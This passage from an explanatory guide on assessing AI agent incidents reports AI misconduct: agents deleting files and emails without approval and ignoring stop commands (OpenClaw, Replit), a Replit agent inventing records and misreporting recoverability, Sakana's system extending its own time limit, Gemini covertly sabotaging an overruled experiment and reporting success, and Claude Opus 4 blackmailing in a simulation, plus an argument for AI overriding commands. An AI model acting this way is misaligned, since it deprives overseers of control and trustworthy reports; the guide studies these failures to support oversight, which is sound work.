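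After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overreach were still 40% lower in runs where the agent asked. Cautious models are therefore less likely to explain the whole difference. The adjustment doesn't rule out the explanation above, because tasks in the same subject area can have very different boundaries. The bias could also run the other way if agents ask mostly when a task is difficult, in which case asking lowers the odds by more than 40%. To find out, researchers would have to require agents to ask questions in a random selection of runs.

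Even then, the result would depend on who answers. The study's simulated user always replied and always refused to allow an excluded action, but a busy bookkeeper might approve one without reading the request.

### When nobody wrote the limits down

People seldom list everything an agent mustn't do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how programming agents behave when they have to work out the limits themselves. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup that holds the only copy of some important passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

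The full test had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, covering four agent products and six models. Each scenario came in two versions, identical except that only one stated what the user had agreed to. In a paired comparison, Claude Code overreached in none of the runs with this statement and in 17.1% of the runs without it. Removing the statement also raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model that the researchers could compare across products.

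So an assessor should find out whether the limit was in writing. Deleting a file after reading a rule against it is more worrying than misinterpreting a vague request. Agents do not always follow written limits, though. Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied complaints about agents on Reddit and identified 6,623 failures, 863 of which involved an agent ignoring an explicit instruction.

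In Qu and colleagues' results, overreach rates depended more on the product than on the model. Three products that let agents proceed fairly freely had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, depending on the model. OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the products.

AuthorizationBench also included OpenHands but found little difference between harnesses, with averages from 18.1% to 19.7%. The two studies used different tasks and set-ups, so OpenHands itself probably doesn't protect users, and the rule about when it must pause probably matters more. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) similarly found from 695 documented incidents that what people could see, stop and undo depended on how the agent was configured, not on the model alone.

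In a later study, *SNARE* (2026), 19.51% of harmless requests led to unauthorised actions across four agent products and five models. Its scenarios were designed to draw out this behaviour, so the similarity to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% doesn't establish a general rate of one in five.

### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent could avoid most overreach by asking about everything, but it would then be of little use. Of the 6,623 failures Mittal and colleagues found, 276 (4.2%) involved an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without seeking permission, and 81 (1.2%) involved an agent asking when it should have carried on. Another 498 (7.5%) involved work outside the task.

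Users therefore complained about missing questions more than three times as often as about needless ones. But people choose what to post, and they are more likely to write about a deleted database than an unnecessary pop-up, so this doesn't show that missing questions are three times as common. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures they reported experiencing most often bore almost no relation to those that appeared most often on Reddit.

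The same users rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a five-point scale. But together these questions take up limited time that the bookkeeper needs for checking doubtful payments, so a good contract also lists decisions the agent should make alone.

### Approving each step and approving the result

A person may approve every step an agent takes without approving the overall result. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that this gap in oversight is common. Users describe a task, and software grants or withholds permission for single operations, but the consequences depend on what all the operations do together. An approval record could therefore show that every operation was approved without showing their combined effect.

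In Huang's main example, an investor used an agent from the software company Replit to build a product on top of a contacts database. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, made up about four thousand users to hide the damage, and wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. In another example, Amazon's coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

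Neither example fits the argument very well, because in both cases at least one operation was itself unauthorised. Wang and colleagues quote the Replit agent's admission that it deleted the database "without permission" during a freeze on changes, and report that Amazon's tool acted without the sign-off two people were supposed to give. The same is true of another of Huang's cases, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a researcher's emails after she had told it only to make suggestions.

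Suppose the invoice agent may pay up to £5,000 at a time without approval, and on one day it pays thirty genuine invoices of £1,800. Every payment is within the limit, but together they take £54,000 out of the account and leave too little for wages. The agent hasn't broken a rule, because the company authorised each payment and never considered the total. The sensible response is to add a daily limit.

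The case would be different if the agent received one invoice for £12,000 and paid it in three parts of £4,000. Each payment would again be within the limit, but splitting the invoice would defeat the limit's purpose, which is to make sure a person sees large payments. An assessor would want to know whether the supplier had asked for instalments.

Under a test Huang takes from a Google DeepMind proposal, an instruction defines a task only if somebody can formally specify its expected outcome. Otherwise, the user has granted a licence. By this standard, most work that people give to agents, or to each other, is a licence. It is easier for owners to name a few results they won't accept, such as an overdrawn account or a deleted backup, and make the agent stop before any combination of steps produces one.

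### Authority granted in stages

In Utah, for example, people deliberately gave an AI more autonomy. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with physicians reviewing its work in three stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) says the system treats only adults, doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe oral medicines, and can choose only from treatments that people approved in advance. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

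Accounts of the stages differ. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, relays the company's own description.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | The company, as reported by Lund |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Two doctors independently approve each one |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily | The AI prescribes, and a doctor reviews every case at least weekly |
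| Afterwards | A doctor reviews a sample every week | A doctor reviews a 10% sample every month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system starts at level 5, where a person must approve each action, and moves to about level 7, where it acts first and then notifies a person. The accounts differ in ways that affect how long a patient might use the wrong cream before a doctor notices, which could be a day or a week. An assessor could settle this better from the agreement with the state than from either report.

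The same action by this AI can be authorised or forbidden depending on the date. In the second stage, the state allows it to issue a prescription that no doctor has seen, but doing so in the first stage would be overreach. Prescribing an oral medicine would be overreach at any stage.

Before each increase in autonomy, the AI must also reach 95% agreement with doctors and have no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. These conditions are sensible, but the first stage can't prove much about rare harms. If 3% of patients had a serious reaction, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 100 patients. With 500 patients, there would be the same chance of missing a reaction that affects about 0.6%.

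The final stage involves less checking. If doctors would disagree with 5% of 1,000 prescriptions, a random 10% sample would include only about 5 of those 50 cases. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch some of the others, and the risk is more acceptable for topical acne treatment, where mistakes tend to do limited harm.

People can still dispute authority granted this carefully. Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox* explains that a company signs an agreement with the state's AI office and the agency that regulates its field, and that the agreement can adjust how a specific rule applies during the test. But Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can't waive federal law, and asks whether the system needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic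 Response* (2026) replies to a letter of concern from 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board about an earlier pilot involving an AI called Doctronic. Such disputes are about whether people should have granted the authority, so they are not evidence that the AI took it.

### Refusing and preventing

An AI may also disagree with an instruction and decline to follow it. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that good AI teammates should sometimes do this. Her example is a guide dog that sees a car and refuses its handler's command to cross the road.

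Mirsky sets out five steps for this kind of disobedience. The AI must hold a standing goal, such as keeping the handler safe. It works out what the person wants now, infers how they plan to get it, and checks whether the plan conflicts with the standing goal. If it does, the AI can suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

That last step covers very different behaviour. Mirsky places a dog that refuses to cross at level 2 of her scale of autonomy. A dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3, because it briefly takes control of their route. At level 4, a warehouse robot might break through a fence to remove explosives from a fire. The first dog only withholds its help, while the second dog and the robot also decide what happens next.

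An assessor needs to distinguish between an AI refusing to do something and preventing other people from doing it. A useful test is whether the overseer is still free to get it done another way. If the invoice agent won't pay a bill it considers fraudulent, the bookkeeper can log in to the bank and pay it herself. If the agent also locks the supplier's account so that she can't, it has taken the decision away from her.

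The criterion works well in that case, but other cases show that it needs additions. First, the overseer has to know about the refusal. If an agent leaves a bill unpaid without saying so, or falsely reports that it has paid, the bookkeeper has no reason to look for another way to pay it.

For a refusal to leave overseers in control, they also need another way to do the task in time. Suppose the agent announces five minutes before a deadline that it won't make a payment, and nobody else has the bank password. The company will miss the payment, as it would if the agent had locked the account. But the agent didn't create this dependence, and the company could remove it by giving the bookkeeper a password. An assessor should record a refusal that left no alternative, and treat it as ambiguous unless the agent chose the timing or removed the alternative.

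The criterion doesn't work for an instruction to stop. An agent that keeps sending payments after the bookkeeper tells it to stop is acting without permission rather than withholding help, even if she is still free to unplug it. Refusals to act and refusals to stop therefore need separate entries in the assessor's notes.

Finally, people sometimes authorise prevention. They train guide dogs to pull handlers out of danger, and banks install fraud filters to block payments that customers have requested. The warehouse robot's owner could likewise allow it to cross the fence in a fire. Without such a rule, crossing would be overreach even if it saved lives, though the owner might well decide afterwards to permit it.

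Mirsky's case for disobedience is strongest when the machine has information the person lacks, as when a guide dog sees a car that its handler can't. It is weaker when both can see the same invoice and the agent is just more confident. The off-switch game showed that an overconfident agent can leave people worse off by bypassing them, so a rule that lets an agent refuse is much safer than one that lets it override people.

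A model's developer may have set rules about what the model can decide. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and an assessor should check the version in force when the system acted. If the developer allows its model to decline a task, a refusal can be authorised even if the user never mentioned that option. Permission to decline doesn't by itself allow the model to stop the user from going ahead.

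### Sorting the findings

Once the contract is written, an assessor can sort most findings into three groups. A forbidden action shows that the agent overreached, but it doesn't by itself show why the agent acted or whether it meant to avoid its overseers.

**Authorised**

- The agent acted without asking, and its instructions or settings allowed that kind of action.
- It made a mistake while doing work that somebody had assigned to it, and broke no limit.
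- It declined a task, said so, and left people able to do the task another way.

**Ambiguous**

- No instruction, setting or policy from before the incident covers the action.
- The contract allowed every step, but nobody had considered the combined result.
- The agent openly declined a task that nobody else could do in time.

**Forbidden**

- The agent did something that its instructions excluded, whether or not any harm followed.
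- It took a step that required approval without getting it.
- It continued after somebody with the authority to stop it had told it to stop.
- It prevented other people from doing a task, and nobody had given it the power to do so.

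## Find out whether anyone could still intervene, and why not

An assessor has to find out whether the overseer had a real chance to overrule the agent and, if she didn't, what took that chance away. Knowing whether the agent stayed within its authorised scope doesn't answer either question.

### Put the events in order

The assessor needs to know when the agent decided, when it acted, when it gave notice, when a person tried to intervene and when the effect became permanent. For the duplicate invoice, the records might look like this:

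| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides to pay | 10:01 | The harness's record of the model's output |
| It sends the payment | 10:02 | The bank |
| It writes a log entry | 10:02 | The log |
| The payment becomes final | 10:12 | The bank's rules on recalls |
| The bookkeeper reads the entry | 11:00 | Her login history |
| She tries to cancel the payment | 11:04 | The bank |

Notice takes up two rows because the agent wrote the entry almost an hour before anyone read it. The payment became final 48 minutes before the bookkeeper knew about it, so she had no intervention window. The fault lies in how the company arranged its notices. An assessor who looked only at the log would think the bookkeeper had ten minutes to cancel the payment and did nothing. If she had pressed "cancel" at 10:08 and the money had gone anyway, she would have acted in time, and the assessor would need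 to find out why her command failed.

Where possible, the times should come from records that the agent doesn't write, such as the bank's. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the system that acted may also produce the explanation and the check that justify its action. A short summary of a long task can also hide the step that mattered.

They recommend following a single act through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation (a way for the people affected to challenge it). This is more informative than listing the system's safety features, because a feature may not cover that act. A system might have a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages, or ask for approval of a payment it has already made.

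Shi and DiFranzo also looked for these stages in 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. The traces that agents leave were clearly described in 37 documents, but only 6 clearly described where checkpoints sit, and only 2 clearly described recovery. These counts suggest that an assessor will usually find it easier to learn what an agent did than when someone could have stopped it. We can't tell from them how many systems lack these controls, because developers may have some that they don't publish.

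### Trace the control loop

Safety engineers use a technique called STPA to find out why an intervention failed. It is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which somebody or something has to keep a system within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control fails. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies both to AI.

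An STPA analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. The analyst then lists the control actions that would be dangerous if someone left them out, got them wrong or mistimed them, and works out how each failure could happen. Engineers usually do this analysis before an accident. An assessor can use the same diagram afterwards, starting from the intervention that failed and checking each part of the control loop.

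| Part | In the accounts office | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The log or alert that shows what the agent did | It is late, incomplete or false |
| Controller | The bookkeeper, including what she believes about the agent | She isn't looking, misreads the situation or doesn't know which control to use |
| Actuator | The cancel button, the spending limit or the off switch | Her command doesn't arrive, or it stops one payment and not the next |
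| Feedback | Confirmation that her command worked | She thinks she has stopped the agent, but it carries on |

Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. The same is true of the people and other software involved. Suppose the agent emails the bookkeeper an alert after every payment, and her email program files automated messages in a folder that she checks on Fridays. All three are doing what they are supposed to, yet she can't stop a payment on Monday.

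Once the assessor has found the break, they need to find out who or what caused it, because only a break that the agent caused can be subversion of oversight. The installer may instead have chosen an hourly log, a software update may have disabled a button, or the bookkeeper may have muted her alerts.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case in which an AI interfered with a control. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to extend it instead of making the experiments faster. But it may have treated the limit as another programming error to fix. Barrett and colleagues leave alignment out of their framework, so it can show that an agent changed a control but not what the agent was trying to achieve.

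### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The plane had a system called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again 5 seconds later.

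On this flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, so MCAS kept responding to a danger that didn't exist. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives a second-by-second account of what followed. At one point MCAS pushed the nose down for 4 seconds, and the captain trimmed it back up for 4. Five seconds later MCAS pushed it down for another 3 seconds, and he trimmed it up for 3.

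This happened more than 20 times in about six minutes, until the captain handed the controls to the first officer. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, the automatic system trimmed the nose down for at least 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for 10 seconds.

MCAS applied a fixed rule to a false reading, and under that rule it tried again after 5 seconds. It had no aim of its own, although someone who saw only these figures might think it was fighting its pilots. An AI agent can produce the same pattern. If the bookkeeper cancels a payment but the invoice still appears as unpaid, the agent may pay it again every time she cancels. An assessor should look for a retry rule of this kind before concluding that an agent is resisting correction.

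The timeline shows that the captain could overrule each movement, since he noticed it and reversed it within seconds. But the crew didn't use the pair of cutout switches in the cockpit that would have disconnected MCAS and stopped it from acting again. A different crew had used them when the same fault occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. According to the NTSB, that crew's captain switched the system off, tried it again, saw the problem return almost at once and switched it off for the rest of the flight.

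The rest of the loop helps explain why the second crew might not have found the right control. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, as well as warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer spent several minutes finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. FlightGlobal reports that nobody had made the crew aware of the previous flight's problems. The investigators also cited the lack of guidance on MCAS in the flight manuals and pilot training (quoted in The Jakarta Post, 2019).

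Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but the NTSB found that it hadn't simulated the false sensor reading or the accompanying alarms. In control-loop terms, the actuator worked, but the pilots, who were the controllers, lacked the information they needed to choose it. Long before the flight, people had broken the loop through the design, the manuals and the safety tests.

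Knowing about an off switch isn't always enough, because the switch can work and still leave effects that the overseer can't reverse. When the same kind of fault struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down further but left the stabiliser where it was, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that the system was later reconnected, after which it pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

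### The F-16 that pulls itself up

Some systems that act without permission leave the pilot much better able to intervene. The F-16 fighter has an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, which compares the aircraft's course with a digital map of the terrain. Lockheed Martin, the maker, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that when the system predicts a crash, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The pilot doesn't have to act, but can override the system.

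If a system is meant to act when its operator can't, requiring it to ask for approval first would defeat its purpose. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee pilot who lost consciousness under high acceleration. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled his aircraft away from the ground when he could neither approve the manoeuvre nor make it himself.

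MCAS and Auto GCAS differ in how much control they leave the pilot. Both act before the pilot agrees and both have an override, so neither fact shows which one is dangerous. MCAS intervened while the crew were flying the aircraft, and their trim switches stopped it for only 5 seconds at a time. Auto GCAS waits until the pilot has almost no time left to save himself. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Its designers therefore ranked the pilot's freedom to fly low or in close formation above preventing collisions.

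Boeing's changes after the Lion Air crash support the same conclusion. The revised MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Boeing also added information to the manuals and training. MCAS still acts first, but a pilot who overrules it should no longer have to do so again 5 seconds later.

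An override that always works isn't necessarily ideal. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, notes that pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override Auto GCAS at any time. Extensive testing and discussions with other test pilots changed that attitude. A disoriented pilot who feels level while diving might cancel the manoeuvre that would save him. The toddler in the self-driving car presents the same difficulty, except that the pilot is competent for most of the flight.

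The comparison is limited because crash investigators examined MCAS, whereas most of these accounts of Auto GCAS come from its maker and the air force that flies it. Those accounts are good evidence of how its designers meant it to work, but weaker evidence of how often it interferes with pilots.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, while she repeatedly told it to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people control an agent on their own computer by sending it messages. Goldman (2026) reports that the same workflow had worked for Yue for weeks in a test inbox.

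Yue then asked the agent to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced her posts, describes the screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes.

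TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman reports that it deleted the whole inbox. The screenshots show it searching Gmail and moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover them. None of these sources establishes whether or when the deletions became permanent.

Yue thought that the agent had lost her instruction to wait. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw compacts it by replacing the older parts with a summary. By her account, the real inbox was large enough to trigger this compaction, and the instruction disappeared in the process. She had never seen this fault with the test inbox.

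The explanation is plausible, but CoClaw, an anonymous website, points out that the public record doesn't independently establish the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue on another possible cause. She said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but might have missed something.

The agent's own account doesn't help much in establishing whether it had lost the instruction to wait for approval. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue asked afterwards whether it remembered that she had told it to wait, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could agree with her whether or not the text had been available to it during the deletions.

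### Why a failed stop command doesn't prove resistance

Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting emails. It doesn't explain why the agent continued, because Yue's messages telling it to stop were new. In the control loop, her sensor worked, since she could see the commands on her phone, and she responded within a minute or so. The failure came somewhere between her sending the messages and the agent's next action. An assessor with the full logs could distinguish several possibilities:

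| What happened to the message | What the logs would show | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The harness held it until the agent finished its task | The model received it after the last deletion | The model had no chance to obey |
| The model received it, but a script it had already started kept running | No new deletion commands after the message | The agent had no reliable way to halt its own work |
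| The model received it but carried on with the task | New deletion commands, with no attempt to avoid being stopped | The model follows instructions unreliably |
| The model received it and worked to prevent the stop | Steps to hide the deletions, block the user or keep the process alive | Possible shutdown resistance, which needs testing |

The screenshots show the agent issuing new commands, so a script left running can't be the whole explanation. They don't show when the model received each message, so the harness may have held messages back. None of the reports describes the agent trying to stop Yue from shutting down its processes, but this is only weak evidence that it wouldn't have resisted, because it may not have known she was about to do it.

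Whatever the explanation, the agent overreached by taking steps that needed approval and carrying on after its owner had told it to stop. But the evidence doesn't show that it was trying to keep her from controlling it. As in the 737, an off switch could disconnect the whole system, but the controls within easiest reach didn't stop it.

### Power that people let lapse

Yue was watching her agent and trying to stop it, but other overseers have all the controls they need and have stopped using them. The assessor has to look for this too.

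Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people oversee an AI agent differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the time they have used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often. Counting each stretch of work by Claude as a turn, users with about 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

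Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. This is reasonable, since someone who interrupts must be paying some attention. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how well people catch dangerous actions. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. In addition, people who distrusted the tool may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

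Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

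*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires. The agent produces more material than its overseer can follow, so she starts approving requests without much thought. As she does less of the work herself, she gets less practice at the skills needed to spot mistakes. She also loses track of what is going on and finds it harder to take over when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

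Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage might spread to later models. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach a model to repeat behaviour that a careful person would have rejected.

Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other uses of automation, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It doesn't follow people overseeing agents for a year to measure which skills they lose. But the mechanism is plausible in the accounts office, where a bookkeeper who hasn't matched an invoice to an order since last spring may open every alert and still fail to recognise a duplicate.

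*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives a more direct but small-scale view of how people oversee agents, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. The developers set limits for their agents beforehand, planned the work with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. They found the agents' code hard to review, so they took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests only reveal the faults they check for, so relying on them this way leaves some mistakes unnoticed. The interviews don't show how common this habit is, and 12 of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers. But the developers were skilled and used agents often, and people with less experience will probably find oversight harder.

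Passi and Singh reached a similar view from their fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory. They found that timely intervention depends on three other things: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it is doing, and having some control over how it works. Without these, a person with a pause button can't tell when to press it. They also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Passi wrote or co-wrote all three works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

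An assessor who finds that the bookkeeper stopped checking should go on to ask why. Passi and Singh warn that users can be blamed for failures that other people helped cause. If the agent sent her thirty doubtful payments an hour, she could never have kept up, and her employer was the one who had let the power to intervene lapse.

### Would it help to approve every action?

Anthropic opposes rules that would require an agent to ask before every action, which is the obvious way to let people intervene. It argues that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but it also has evidence that people stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue.

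Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This proves little on its own, because most requests are probably safe. So Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

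The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. This could explain the low overall rate, but it explains the drop during a session less well, because they had just as little at stake at the start. AuthorizationBench assumed a user who always refuses forbidden actions, and the result also shows that this assumption was generous.

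Anthropic tested its automated alternative, a classifier that checks each action and blocks risky ones, on the same commands. It stopped 937 of them and missed 116, of which the testers caught 6. Having the testers approve everything as well would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have interrupted them for each approval.

These figures are strong evidence against asking people to approve everything, but they don't show that human approval is useless. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of them probably just want the work done differently, so the rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. A classifier also can't replace the owner's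 authority. It might detect a suspicious payment, but it won't have information about her decision to withhold money from a supplier until a dispute is over.

An approval in the log proves only that somebody clicked a button. To find out whether the bookkeeper considered the duplicate payment, the assessor can check whether the request showed her the supplier and the order number, how long she took to answer, and how often she had refused earlier requests. If this was her fortieth request that morning and she approved it after two seconds, nobody was exercising control through the approval step.

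## Compare what the AI said with what it did

An agent sends notices to its overseer, may answer questions afterwards, and often produces a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do. An assessor can compare these with the agent's actions to find out whether the overseer had good reason to rely on what the agent said.

### Four tests for a notice

When an agent acts first and notifies its overseer later, the notice gives her her only chance to respond. The agent should therefore send it promptly and without being asked, and it should be complete and true.

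| Test | What to check | A failure in the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Did it arrive while she could still act on it? | The agent reports a payment after the bank's deadline for recalls |
| Complete | Did it include everything that would have changed her next step? | The agent reports the payment but not that the supplier's bank details were new |
| True | Does it match records that the agent didn't write? | The agent logs a duplicate as a new invoice |
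| Unprompted | Did the agent send it before anyone asked? | The agent mentions the duplicate only when she asks about it |

A false notice may be an honest mistake, for example if the bank wrongly confirmed a payment and the agent logged it as paid. The problem is more serious if the bank reported a failure and the agent still logged the payment as paid. Some companies set up their agents to report only on request, so the assessor should also check the settings before counting a missing notice against the agent.

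*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an AI's notice was prompt but misleading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment because it thought this would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post. Gemini then secretly changed the run so that the experiment had no effect, and reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully" with no operational errors.

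The run had finished without errors, so the statement was literally true, but it left out the local change, which the project lead most needed to know about. Gemini had considered mentioning the change and decided not to. It admitted what it had done only after she asked whether the summary had left out any local changes.

In 20 runs of this scenario, Gemini interfered with the experiment 19 times. It hid the interference in 11 runs and disclosed it in the other eight. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once. The remaining ten models never hid one in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes interfered openly. Open interference is still overreach, but the team can reverse it because they know about it.

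These figures don't rank the models reliably, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by searching for failures, especially in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A model that hid its interference 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of never doing so in 20 runs.

### Why a false notice weighs more than a late one

Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent pay a duplicate £1,800 invoice every week. If its notice of the first duplicate arrives a day late, the bookkeeper can't recall the £1,800, but she can correct the fault before the next payment. If the agent logs each duplicate as a new invoice, she may not find out until she prepares the quarterly accounts. By then the agent has made 13 duplicate payments and the company has lost £23,400.

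A late notice keeps the overseer from stopping or reversing one decision. A false one also keeps her from changing the system, because she doesn't know that anything needs changing. She may even give the agent more freedom because its record looks good. A selective notice can have the same effect and is harder to catch, because every statement in it may be accurate.

Once an assessor finds one false notice, they have to recheck the agent's earlier notices against outside records. But a late notice of a single transfer that empties the account could do more damage than a year of false entries about stationery. If notices repeatedly arrive just after the deadline for recalling a transfer, the assessor should find out what determines their timing.

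### How the AI describes its overseers

Obstacle language treats an overseer's veto only as an interruption to avoid, as one of the robots in the off-switch game did. An agent that writes "the bookkeeper will probably reject this" is only making a prediction, but if it adds "so I'll send it after she leaves", it is using that prediction to avoid her veto.

The words matter less than whether the agent also blocked her, so an assessor should record the two separately.

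| Obstacle language? | Blocking action? | Example | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The agent pays an invoice and sends a full notice | No warning sign, but little reassurance if nobody has tried to overrule it |
| Yes | No | It writes that her checks are holding up payments, then waits for them | A reason to watch it more closely, but the overseer still has control |
| No | Yes | It switches off her alerts and describes them as clutter | She has lost a control, whatever the reason, and someone should restore it before investigating further |
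| Yes | Yes | It writes that she would cancel a payment, then hides the payment from her | The strongest evidence of subversion of oversight |

Gemini's behaviour in the simulation belongs in the last row. It reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team "would likely simply restart it", and concluded that it should "intervene subtly". The project lead had considered its objections and rejected them, but Gemini treated her decision as something that would undo its plan rather than as a reason to reconsider.

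Sakana AI's research system, which tried to extend its own time limit, may belong in the third row. If it simply treated the limit as an error to fix, a search of its reasoning for alarming words could have found nothing, even though it had interfered with a control.

An agent in the second row may simply disagree with its overseers. People complain about their managers and still follow instructions. An agent that states an objection openly also gives its overseer useful information. If a company punished every complaint in a trace, it might teach its agents to stop writing them down.

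### The blackmail experiments of 2025

The best-known evidence of AI systems acting against overseers comes from experiments on "agentic misalignment" that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. They gave models a job at a simulated company and access to its emails. In one test, according to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting it would be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

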